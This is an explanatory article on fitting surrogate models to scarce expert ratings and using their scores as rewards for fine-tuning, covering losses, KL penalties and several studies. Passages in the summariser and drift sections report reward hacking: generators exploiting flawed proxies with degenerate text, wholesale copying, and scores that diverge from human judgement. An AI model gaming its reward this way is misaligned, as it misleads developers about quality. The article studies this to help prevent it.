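# Training a Surrogate on a Few Expert Ratings and Using It as the Reward for Fine-Tuning

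## How a few expert ratings become a training reward

Generative models now write clinical notes, research plans and arguments that only a specialist can judge well. Developers improve these models by fine-tuning them, which means training an already capable model further towards a narrower goal. Many forms of fine-tuning need a score for every output the model produces during training. When only a physician or a working scientist can give a trustworthy score, experts don't have enough time to score every output. Developers therefore often collect a small number of expert ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the scores.

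A fine-tuning run may require scores for 100,000 outputs. An expert who needs ten minutes for each can rate about fifty in a working day, so rating them all would take 2,000 working days, or roughly eight years. Many runs are larger. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project to train a mathematics model, sampled 64 outputs for each of about 144,000 questions, or more than nine million outputs in a single pass through the questions.

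The generator is the model that developers fine-tune (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy), and the surrogate is the model that predicts expert ratings. When the generator is trained to raise the surrogate's score, that score is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the score the expert would have given. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) formally states the method's premise that if the proxy is a good one, raising its average should also raise the average true reward.

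### The five steps

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a study from OpenAI, set out the procedure for language models in nearly its present form. Developers first sample and keep the generator's responses to a set of prompts, because the surrogate will have to be accurate on the kind of text this generator writes.

Experts then rate the samples. A rating can be a score or a label, on one criterion or several, or a choice of the best among a few outputs. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, which in the best case carry more information than a choice. They gave this up because two good labellers would use the scale differently, and everyone's scores drifted as the generator changed. Picking the best of four outputs worked better, and it spread the time spent reading a long prompt over several judgements.

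The third step is to fit the surrogate. Developers usually take a copy of a language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single number, and train it until that number tracks the ratings. The loss function depends on the form of the ratings. A surrogate can agree with raters almost as often as they agree with each other. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained one on comparisons of Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the follow-up to the 2019 study, and tested it on news summaries. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between labellers. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data added only about 1.1% to the surrogate's accuracy.

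The fourth step is fine-tuning. The generator produces outputs, the surrogate scores them, and training shifts the generator towards outputs that score well. Because no expert has to rate each output, training can use millions of scores. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million outputs with a surrogate trained on at most 60,000 human labels.

The last step is to draw new outputs from the current, fine-tuned generator, called on-policy samples, and have experts rate them. The old ratings cannot replace these new ones because they concern text that the generator no longer writes. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers that trained it, because a good result then shows only that the model has fitted those labellers' judgement, including any bad habits.

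The fresh ratings can be used to retrain the surrogate, and the steps start over. Ziegler and colleagues tried doing this continuously, but the software was hard to debug, and by the time they spotted a careless labeller, the bad labels were sometimes already in the surrogate's training data. They recommended large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues worked that way. Later systems also retrain the surrogate in some form. DeepSeekMath retrained its scoring model on the generator's newer outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes retraining every few hundred training steps on grades from a stronger model that stands in for the expert.

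### Ways of using a score

Suppose the generator answers one prompt four times and the surrogate scores the answers 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. These scores are the first row of a worked example in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The next step depends on the fine-tuning method.

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring answer and discards the rest. The generator does not change, so every prompt requires generating n answers. A larger n raises the winning score, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that it also raises the risk that the winner exploits a flaw in the surrogate. The top score among a thousand answers is more likely to be a scoring error than the top score among four. Rejection sampling, a related method, collects the winners over many prompts and trains the generator to imitate them.

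Reinforcement learning uses all four answers. It makes an answer more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse, so it needs an estimate of the expected score. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network, typically about as large as the generator, to make this estimate. DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which avoids the additional network by comparing the answers to one prompt with each other. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.425 and the standard deviation about 0.19, so the four answers get roughly +1.4, −0.7, +0.4 and −1.2. Training makes the first and third answers more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to those numbers.

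Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the generator currently ranks the rejected answer higher. In its original form, DPO has no separate surrogate, and the generator trains on people's choices between two answers. When developers have only a few hundred expert ratings, they can let a surrogate make these choices, for instance preferring an answer it scores 0.7 to one it scores 0.2, and so turn a small set of ratings into a large set of preferences.

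### The penalty on drift

A surrogate has seen a narrow range of text. If the generator wanders out of that range, the surrogate still produces a number, but nobody has any reason to trust it. The usual objective therefore has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an output and r the surrogate's score, so the first term is the expected proxy reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution of the fine-tuned generator π has moved from that of the original π₀. Sampling outputs from π and averaging the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) gives an estimate of it. If the original generator would produce an output once in 1,000 tries and the fine-tuned one produces it once in 10, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6. The penalty then lowers that output's score by 0.46 with β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and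 colleagues used for news summaries, and by 0.14 with β at 0.03, their value for Reddit posts.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO. The best generator multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at first and score 0.7 and 0.5, the higher-scoring one ends up about seven times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and nearly 800 times as likely at β = 0.03. Yet the scores differ by only 0.2, and a score may well be off by that much.

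Ziegler and colleagues also trained a generator without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews in place of the human rater. The generator ended up producing continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The penalty keeps the text within the surrogate's range and also preserves variety, since a generator that collapses onto one high-scoring answer has moved very far from where it began. In the style experiments, the labellers judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

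Lambert reports that this penalty is still the most popular safeguard in 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge that limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without fixing the flaw. The same paper notes that some large training runs now omit the penalty. In its clearest example, however, the rewards come from fixed rules rather than a model's prediction of an expert's ratings.

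### Rating the outcome or the decision

Many expert tasks end in a decision, such as whether to operate or which experiment to run. Labels based on how these decisions turned out are often easy to get, since the outcomes can be observed, but a good decision can turn out badly. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gives this as the basic objection to scoring decisions by their results, which depend partly on things outside the decision maker's control. Helzner also concedes that asking experts which choice was right is expensive, and that the answer can depend on which experts one asks.

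When labels record only outcomes, a surrogate trained on a few cases may learn partly from luck. Suppose a bypass operation would relieve a patient's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 2% of the people who have it. If a surrogate learns from fifty decisions to operate on patients like him, and the labels record only survival, on average one decision will be labeled bad because the patient died. That decision was as sound as the other forty-nine, but the surrogate may associate the bad label with whatever set that patient's record apart, perhaps his age or the phrasing of the note. Such accidents average out over a million cases, but they may not over the few hundred that this method usually works with.

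Asking for a rating of the decision helps only if the rater ignores the result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey about a physician's decision to operate. One group read that 8% of patients die from the operation and that this patient survived. The other read that 2% die and that this patient died. On a scale from −3 to 3, the first physician's decision got an average rating of 1.66 and the second's got 0.88, although the second physician had taken the smaller risk. The respondents were members of the public, and specialists might do better. Still, the obvious precaution is to show raters only what the decision maker knew at the time.

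Language models are open to a similar error. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), eleven models wrote a lesson after a run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. On the next run, they chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note, even though they could see the full record of both tools. Adding an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5% but did not eliminate the error.

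### The summariser that copied

Ratings can also differ systematically from what they are meant to measure, and the 2019 study is the standard example. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on judgements from freelance labellers hired through Scale AI. The labellers were not specialists, but later work uses the same procedure with experts.

The first tasks were about style. The model had to continue a passage from a novel so that it sounded happy or was vividly descriptive. With about 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement, and collecting new labels during training made no difference.

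Fresh labels did matter for summarising Reddit posts and news articles, which took 60,000 labels. In about 65% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summariser whose surrogate kept receiving new labels to one whose surrogate did not. They also preferred its summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. These results were misleading, because the model had learned mainly to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and the same labellers preferred a trivial program that returned the first three sentences of each text.

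One advantage of copying is accuracy. When the researchers checked thirty summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 6 and 6 for the model before fine-tuning. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers also favoured copying because it is much quicker to see that a sentence appears in the source than to work out whether a paraphrase is fair. Two of the researchers chose the same best summary out of four about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. The surrogate had learned the labellers' preferences fairly accurately, and fine-tuning then took those preferences to an extreme.

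Over-optimisation can arise in this setting. It means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. For the summariser, the true reward is the rating the researchers would have given. They rated outputs throughout the experiments but were uneasy about publishing those numbers and reported only the accuracy check, so the study shows the gap between the two rewards but does not locate a turning point.

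A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found a point beyond which more optimisation made the summaries worse. They had trained their labellers much more closely, until labellers and researchers agreed on 77% of a set of comparisons. They then fine-tuned several summarisers against one early surrogate, each with a different penalty on KL divergence, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers liked them less while the surrogate kept predicting gains, and at the strongest optimisation its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. The researchers discovered this decline only because people read the new summaries. Lambert considers such over-optimisation unavoidable in principle wherever the reward is a learned model.

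## The MedGUIDE clinical ratings and how to fit several quality scores at once

The labellers in OpenAI's summarisation experiments gave one verdict on each set of summaries. Specialists often need to rate an output on several criteria, because a medical text can describe a realistic patient and still recommend the wrong drug. A multi-label score contains one rating for each criterion, and a single surrogate can predict all of them. In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) fitted such a surrogate to only 500 rated exam questions about cancer care, using squared error as the loss. Other losses are possible, and each involves different assumptions about what a rating means. These assumptions matter most when ratings are scarce.

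### Five hundred rated questions

MedGUIDE tests whether language models follow clinical guidelines. Li and colleagues took 55 decision trees, covering 17 cancers, from the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. Each path through a tree describes a kind of patient and ends in a recommended next step. Fourteen language models wrote patient histories to fit the paths, and each tree's recommendations became the answer options for its questions. This produced 16,000 multiple-choice questions of uneven quality.

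Six raters scored a random 500 of them from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Clinical plausibility is how realistic the patient is, and clinical utility is how useful the decision is to test. Decision path quality is whether the steps of care make sense under the guideline, and decision path alignment is whether the history matches the path it should illustrate. The last criterion is the clinical accuracy of the answer marked as correct. Written descriptions explain the levels. For example, a 65-year-old smoker with a cough, weight loss and biopsy-confirmed lung cancer earns a 5 for plausibility, and a patient whose localised thyroid cancer was treated with chemotherapy first earns a 1.

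Li and colleagues call all six raters medical experts. One was a third-year medical student, and the others came from stem-cell biology, statistical genetics, epidemiology and general biology. All were aged 24 to 28. Each question received a single final score per criterion, and the paper gives no figure for how closely the raters agreed on these clinical scores.

The surrogate was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters, with five heads, or final layers, one to predict the rating on each criterion. Li and colleagues chose this model in a search over five candidates, four learning rates and between 1 and 16 passes through the data. They settled on five passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which one graphics processor could handle. The loss for a question x was the mean squared error over the five criteria:

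L(x) = (1/5) Σᵢ (R̂ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ(x))²

Here Rᵢ is the expert's rating on criterion i and R̂ᵢ is the prediction. The error on validation questions was 0.28, so a typical prediction missed by about half a level (the square root of 0.28 is 0.53). How good that is depends on how much the ratings varied, which the paper does not report. If they were spread evenly over the five levels, guessing 3 every time would give an error of 2, and 0.28 would be excellent. But if half were 4s and half were 5s, guessing 4.5 every time would give an error of 0.25, which is better than the model's. The reported error may also be slightly too low if the search used the same validation questions to choose the settings.

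The fitted model then scored the other 15,500 questions. Four language models, prompted as judges, scored five more general criteria: clarity, consistency, safety, writing quality and how distinct the answer options were. The 7,747 questions with a lowest score above 2 and an average above 3 stayed in the benchmark.

The scores were used to filter questions written by language models, not as a proxy reward for fine-tuning those models. The filter also put little optimization pressure on the scores. Keeping 48% of a pool moves its distribution by a KL divergence of ln(16,000/7,747), or 0.73, while picking the best of 1,000 outputs moves it by about 5.9. MedGUIDE therefore shows that developers can fit a multi-label surrogate to 500 ratings, but not that the surrogate would stay accurate during fine-tuning.

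### Four losses for the same ratings

Suppose an expert gives an output 4 for clarity and 2 for safety. (In MedGUIDE the language-model judges scored these two criteria, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair.) The surrogate gives the levels from 1 to 5 these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

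To produce such probabilities, each head needs five outputs instead of one. The softmax function turns the five raw numbers z₁ to z₅ into probabilities that sum to one: p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss is then cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability at the level the expert chose, summed over the criteria:

L = −Σ_c log p_c(y_c)

The loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.693 for clarity and −ln 0.40 = 0.916 for safety, which gives a sum of 1.609 and a mean of 0.805. A model that gave every level a 20% chance would average 1.609 per criterion, so this model does much better than uniform guessing. A training step raises the raw number for the expert's level and lowers the other four by amounts proportional to their current probabilities. On safety, it lowers level 3 the most, because that level has the highest probability of the four, 30%.

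Cross-entropy treats the five levels as unrelated categories, so the loss depends only on the probability given to the expert's level and not on how the rest is spread over the other levels. If the surrogate swapped its safety probabilities for 3 and 5, it would give a 30% chance that an output the expert rated 2 was completely safe, but the cross-entropy would still be 0.916.

Squared error does reflect the difference. The expected score, which is the average level weighted by probability, is 3.60 for clarity and 2.65 for safety. These differ from the expert's ratings by 0.40 and 0.65, so the mean squared error is (0.160 + 0.4225)/2 = 0.291. After the exchange, the expected safety score rises to 3.15 and its squared error more than triples. A regression head like MedGUIDE's outputs one number directly instead of probabilities.

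A drawback of squared error is that it treats all steps on the scale as equal. On MedGUIDE's safety scale, 1 means unsafe or harmful, 2 means there are safety concerns, 4 means minor issues and 5 means completely safe. Few physicians would consider the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 4 to 5 in every case. Squared error also pulls the prediction towards the average rating. If half the experts would rate an output 1 and the other half 5, the best prediction is 3, which none of them would give. A softmax over the ratings can instead assign high probability to both 1 and 5.

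Some ratings are yes/no labels from the start, such as whether a note mentions the patient's allergies. An output can earn several of them at once, so each label gets its own probability p, and these need not sum to one. With t equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σ_c [t_c log p_c + (1 − t_c) log(1 − p_c)]

Developers can convert five-level ratings to this form by choosing a cut, such as the "above 2" used in MedGUIDE's filter. The example output then passes on clarity and fails on safety. The surrogate gives levels above 2 a probability of 0.85 on clarity and 0.50 on safety, so the losses are 0.163 and 0.693. This form needs only one output per criterion and suits a surrogate used only to reject bad outputs. It makes a poor reward because a 3 and a 5 get the same label, so the generator gains nothing by improving from 3 to 5.

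An ordinal loss keeps all the cuts. The surrogate predicts whether each rating is above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. For safety, the predicted probabilities of yes are 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and the correct answers for a rating of 2 are yes, no, no and no. The four binary cross-entropies add up to 1.073. Exchanging the probabilities of levels 3 and 5 raises the total to 1.753, because the surrogate then gives the wrong answer a higher probability at the two highest cuts.

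| Loss | Clarity, expert gives 4 | Safety, expert gives 2 | Safety after exchanging 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Yes/no at "above 2" | 0.163 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Four yes/no questions | 0.807 | 1.073 | 1.753 |
| Squared error | 0.160 | 0.423 | 1.323 |

The best-known ordinal model in statistics, the ordered logit, is stricter. It gives each output one score s and places four thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ < ζ₄ on the same scale. The probability of a rating no higher than k is σ(ζ_k − s), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a score of 2 gives level 4 a probability of 0.731 − 0.269, or 46%. Level 5 gets 27% and level 3 gets 22%. Training fits the thresholds as well as the scores, so the steps between levels no longer have to be equal. But the model assumes that one underlying quality determines the rating across the whole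 range from 1 to 5. That can be wrong if, say, medical impossibility separates the 1s from the 2s while a missing detail separates the 4s from the 5s.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines classification and regression losses on the same ratings and adjusts their balance during training. In *TryOnReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated images of people in new clothes on three criteria, each with five levels. They trained with a softmax and cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy ignores the order of the levels, they added a term that compares the gap between two images' expected scores with the gap between their human ratings. Another way to account for order is to give the levels next to the expert's rating a share of the target probability, as in the next case, a judge of conceptual reasoning.

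### Rare levels, correlated criteria and missing ratings

Suppose 2% of the ratings on a criterion are 1s. Then 500 questions give only ten examples, and fewer once some are held out for validation. A softmax has separate weights for each level, so it has to learn level 1 from those ten alone. If there are no 1s, training drives the probability of a 1 towards zero everywhere. An ordered logit works better with so few examples, because all the ratings help to fit its single score and the ten examples are needed only to set a threshold.

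Squared error handles rare levels badly in a different way. When the surrogate is uncertain, it predicts a score near the average, which is usually high. A question that deserves a 2 but gets a predicted 2.4 would pass the MedGUIDE filter, which was meant to remove it. Giving rare levels more weight in the loss makes the surrogate more sensitive to them but also inflates their predicted probabilities, which then need correcting before anyone reads them as frequencies.

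Models of this size can also fit 500 ratings perfectly, which creates a problem for any loss built on logarithms. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove for ordinal losses that once every training example lies between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. There is therefore no finite best solution. Training keeps increasing the scale, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 without any new evidence. They address this by penalizing large thresholds.

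Another problem with summing the loss over criteria is that it treats the five ratings as independent evidence. Raters often form one overall impression and let it influence every score. If the errors in five ratings correlate at 0.7, their average is only about as precise as an average of 1.3 independent ratings. MedGUIDE's 2,500 ratings may therefore contain much less information than 2,500 independent ratings would. Scores on two of its criteria, the quality of the decision path and the history's alignment to it, seem especially likely to be correlated.

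Correlation between criteria can help a surrogate fit them, since they share most of the network. The theory in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that the combined criterion scores correlate positively with overall preference, because better answers tend to be better in several ways. This is reasonable for the answers people have rated. But if clear answers in the sample were nearly always safe, the safety head may have learned to detect clarity. Fine-tuning could then produce clear but unsafe answers, which the surrogate has few or no examples of and would score highly.

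Experts also leave some criteria unrated. The simplest treatment is to skip the missing ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) does this by masking unrated criteria out of the loss and dividing by the number that remain. Filling the gaps with a middle score of 3 would train the surrogate on ratings that nobody gave. But masking is safe only if the gaps are unrelated to quality. An expert who sees a dangerous treatment may not bother to rate the prose, and the surrogate then learns about prose mainly from medically sound outputs. Dividing by the number of ratings also makes a lone rating count five times as much as each rating in a full set of five.

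### Evidence on the choice of loss

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) compared regression with classification for models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. The main training data was PRM800k, in which people had marked steps in mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, a model trained with squared error scored 60.6 and a published classifier with the same base model scored 56.5. The scores for a second pair, built on Llama-3.1-8B, were closer, at 46.9 and 45.3 respectively.

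Both classifiers counted neutral steps as good, so they had less information than the regression models. When Pisano and Navigli used data with only two labels, the difference disappeared, with regression scoring 30.4 and classification 30.6. This probably means the middle label is worth keeping. A three-way softmax would also have kept it, but they did not test one.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal losses on comparisons rather than single ratings. Annotators read two answers and rated their preference on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The other methods added hand-picked margins, weights or target probabilities to a standard comparison loss. Across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the ordered logit with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations. It was clearly worse than another method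 in some of the others. With the Zephyr model on one dataset, for example, it averaged 0.768 on RewardBench, against 0.807 for hand-picked target probabilities.

The ordered logit's clearest advantage was in predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 held-out comparisons, it came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best rival model, with thresholds added after training, did so 48.7% of the time. In a separate test relevant to strict or lenient experts, the researchers shifted every training label by one level. Accuracy hardly changed, because the thresholds moved to compensate. They also report that the average size of the model's errors fell by 87%, from 3.8 to 0.5 points of reward. Part of that fall may only reflect a smaller scale, since the penalty on thresholds also discourages large scores. The number of errors, which does not depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

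*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied the four-questions method to single-output labels from ordinary people's conversations with chatbots, using three questions because the labels had four levels. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each user's next message and classed it as rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. Discarding neutral messages left 186,000 examples. The reward is the expected level, which is 1 plus the three probabilities of yes. In the worked example, the same calculation with four probabilities gives a safety score of 1 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.65.

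The resulting surrogate was well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence closely matched how often it was right. When it chose between two answers, confidence and accuracy differed by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. Peng and colleagues rescaled the confidence on half of the test data before measuring these gaps. The two models also differ in their training data, so the ordinal loss may not explain the better calibration.

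Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned a generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when the surrogate ranked new answers from the generator throughout training, and to 58.6 when it ranked answers collected beforehand. Training with new answers also used eight answers per prompt rather than four, which may explain some of the gap.

Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. WildReward corrected the labels from 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of its data. A smaller version of the surrogate scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases with these corrections, but in only 28.5% without them. The large dataset had not averaged out errors concentrated in one rare kind of output. In a set of 500 ratings, one or two mistaken labels would make up the same share.

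None of these three studies compares softmax, squared error and ordinal losses on the same ratings of single outputs. With a few hundred expert ratings, the main argument for squared error or an ordered logit is that they have fewer weights to fit. Developers can easily test this by training with each loss and comparing the predictions on held-out ratings.

### Four scores from 4,500 members of the public

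A larger set of ratings shows how far more data takes the same kind of fit. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) concerns summaries of public opinion on ten questions, such as tipping, tariffs and health care. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of comments from the public. The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people in the United States, six for each summary. These raters were not experts in summarising, but they were the authority on one criterion, representativeness, which is how well the summary reflects the rater's own opinion. They also scored informativeness, neutrality and whether they would approve of policymakers using the summary. (MENLO, a later case, has four dimensions as well.)

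The surrogate, DeliberationJudge, is a small language model called DeBERTa with four outputs between 0 and 1. It predicts one person's four scores from the question, that person's opinion and the summary. It was trained with the Huber loss, which in this case was equivalent to the squared error MedGUIDE used. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few careless ratings have less effect. Here the changeover point was an error of 1, which no error could exceed because predictions and labels both lie between 0 and 1.

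The raters also compared pairs of summaries, which makes the assumption of equal steps harder to justify. The researchers put both kinds of judgement on one scale, with ratings from 1 to 5 and comparisons from −1 to 7. One step in a comparison therefore counted as much as two steps in a rating, so a one-step error in a comparison added four times as much to the squared-error loss. This ratio was not based on the raters' behaviour. A model trained with an ordinal loss and separate thresholds for the two tasks could have learned the ratio from the data.

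On 900 held-out sets of judgements, the rank correlation between DeliberationJudge and the raters was 0.47 for representativeness, 0.44 for informativeness, 0.49 for neutrality and 0.38 for policy approval, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship between them. GPT-5, a much larger model, reached between 0.13 and 0.37 after seeing five examples. But the researchers split the data at random by rater, and each summary had six raters, so nearly every summary in the test had also appeared in training with other people's scores.

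Two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, gave a cleaner test, and the correlations there were 0.20, 0.05, 0.14 and 0.23. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the same ratings did worse, with −0.004 on informativeness. So the surrogate did not generalise well to new topics even with nine times as many rated items as MedGUIDE had, and a stronger base model did not help. The researchers used DeliberationJudge to rank 18 summarisers and suggest that others could adapt it as a reward. On this evidence, anyone who did so would need new ratings for each new topic.

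### Merging the criteria into one reward

Fine-tuning uses one score per output, so someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. The usual choice is a weighted sum, r = Σ_c w_c r_c, where r_c is the score on criterion c and w_c is its weight. The generator can then increase its reward while doing worse on any criterion, as long as the weighted gains on the others exceed the weighted loss.

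In the worked example, the output scored 3.60 for clarity and 2.65 for safety, an equal-weight average of 3.125. If the generator can also write a bolder version that leaves out the warnings and scores 4.80 for clarity and 1.65 for safety, that version averages 3.225. If the two versions were equally likely at first, fine-tuning with β = 0.1 would make the bolder version e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the original. With the same expert ratings and surrogate, but a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on clarity, the original scores 2.84 and the bolder version 2.28. Fine-tuning would then make the original about 270 times as likely as the bolder version.

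Criteria with equal weights may have very unequal influence on training, because a criterion's influence depends on how much its scores vary among the answers to one prompt. Suppose four answers score 2, 3, 4 and 5 for clarity, and 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 for safety. Their averages are 3.45, 3.90, 4.35 and 4.80, so the least safe answer gets the highest average. Safety scores would bunch together like this if the surrogate had seen few unsafe examples and learned to predict something near the average. The criterion with the least informative ratings would then have the least influence on the generator. Developers can check for this bunching by comparing the spread of each head's predictions with the spread of the expert's ratings.

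Reward models that combine several quality scores can use fixed or learned weights. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes a plain average of five criteria. ArmoRM has 19 criteria and uses a small network to set their weights for each prompt. Learned weights can make safety count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem, but fitting them takes further judgements of overall quality, which are scarce when experts supply them. Because ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt, the generator cannot change them by changing its answer.

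MedGUIDE's filter avoids part of the problem by also requiring a minimum score. Applied to these two criteria, it would keep the original output, whose lowest score is 2.65, and reject the bolder version for its 1.65, however clear it was. If the lowest score itself were the reward, the generator would gain nothing by improving any other score. The lowest of ten noisy predictions also tends to be too low, so one inaccurate head could give a good output a low reward. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum for safety and average the other criteria, provided the surrogate has seen enough ratings near that minimum to predict accurately which outputs fall below it.

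In the virtual try-on study, a generator got worse on a criterion that its reward left out. Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an image model to dress a person in clothes from a photograph of somebody else, and GPT-5 graded the results from 1 to 5. With HPSv3, a general reward for attractive images, visual quality rose from 3.32 to 3.66, but preservation of the person's face, body and pose fell from 3.35 to 2.49. With the average of the study's three criteria as the reward, visual quality reached 3.76 and preservation rose to 3.92. The surrogate that scored these criteria had also trained on about 99,000 comparisons of try-on images, so the separate criteria explain only part of its success.

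## A judge of conceptual reasoning trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, describes a surrogate trained on a few hundred expert ratings to rate criticisms of philosophical arguments, a task with no answer key. Its training target is less strict than that of ordinary cross-entropy, which trains a surrogate to put all its probability on the level an expert chose, even though the same expert might choose the next level up a week later.

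### Rating the criticism instead of the conclusion

People who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is a good one, even though nobody can check whether it is the right moral theory. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents the training data, called LMCA, which is based on this idea. Each item pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on centrality (how much the position depends on the point under attack), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and focus on a single issue. They also give an overall rating.

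One position text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports a belief, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, as an untrained judge, gave it 0.9. Another critique objects that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, and the same three raters gave it between 0.95 and 1.

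The first version of LMCA had 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the ratings, and five other people the rest. A short item took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so at ten minutes each, Cooper's ratings alone would have taken about four weeks of full-time work. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026.

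### From ten digits to one rating

A language model usually rates a critique by reasoning in text and ending with a number. This is slow, and the ratings vary between attempts, so developers average several. Training a model to do this well would also require experts to write out good reasoning for every item. The researchers instead asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for a single digit from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighting each digit k by the model's probability p_k for it, and divided the result, Σₖ k·p_k, by 9 to put it on the experts' scale.

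The simplest loss would be the squared difference between this average and the expert's rating, but very different distributions can have the same average. On the experts' scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), equal weight on 0 and 1 averages 0.5, just as full confidence in 0.5 does. In digits, half the probability on 0 and half on 9 averages 4.5, and so does a tenth on every digit. If the expert's rating is 0.5, the squared error is zero in all these cases, so training has nothing to correct. A rating averaged from the two extremes is also unstable, because moving ten percentage points of probability from 0 to 9 raises it by 0.9 of a digit, while moving the same amount from 4 to 5 raises it by only 0.1.

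The researchers therefore trained the whole distribution towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

q_k = exp(−(k − μ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(j − μ)²/2σ²)

L = −Σₖ q_k log p_k

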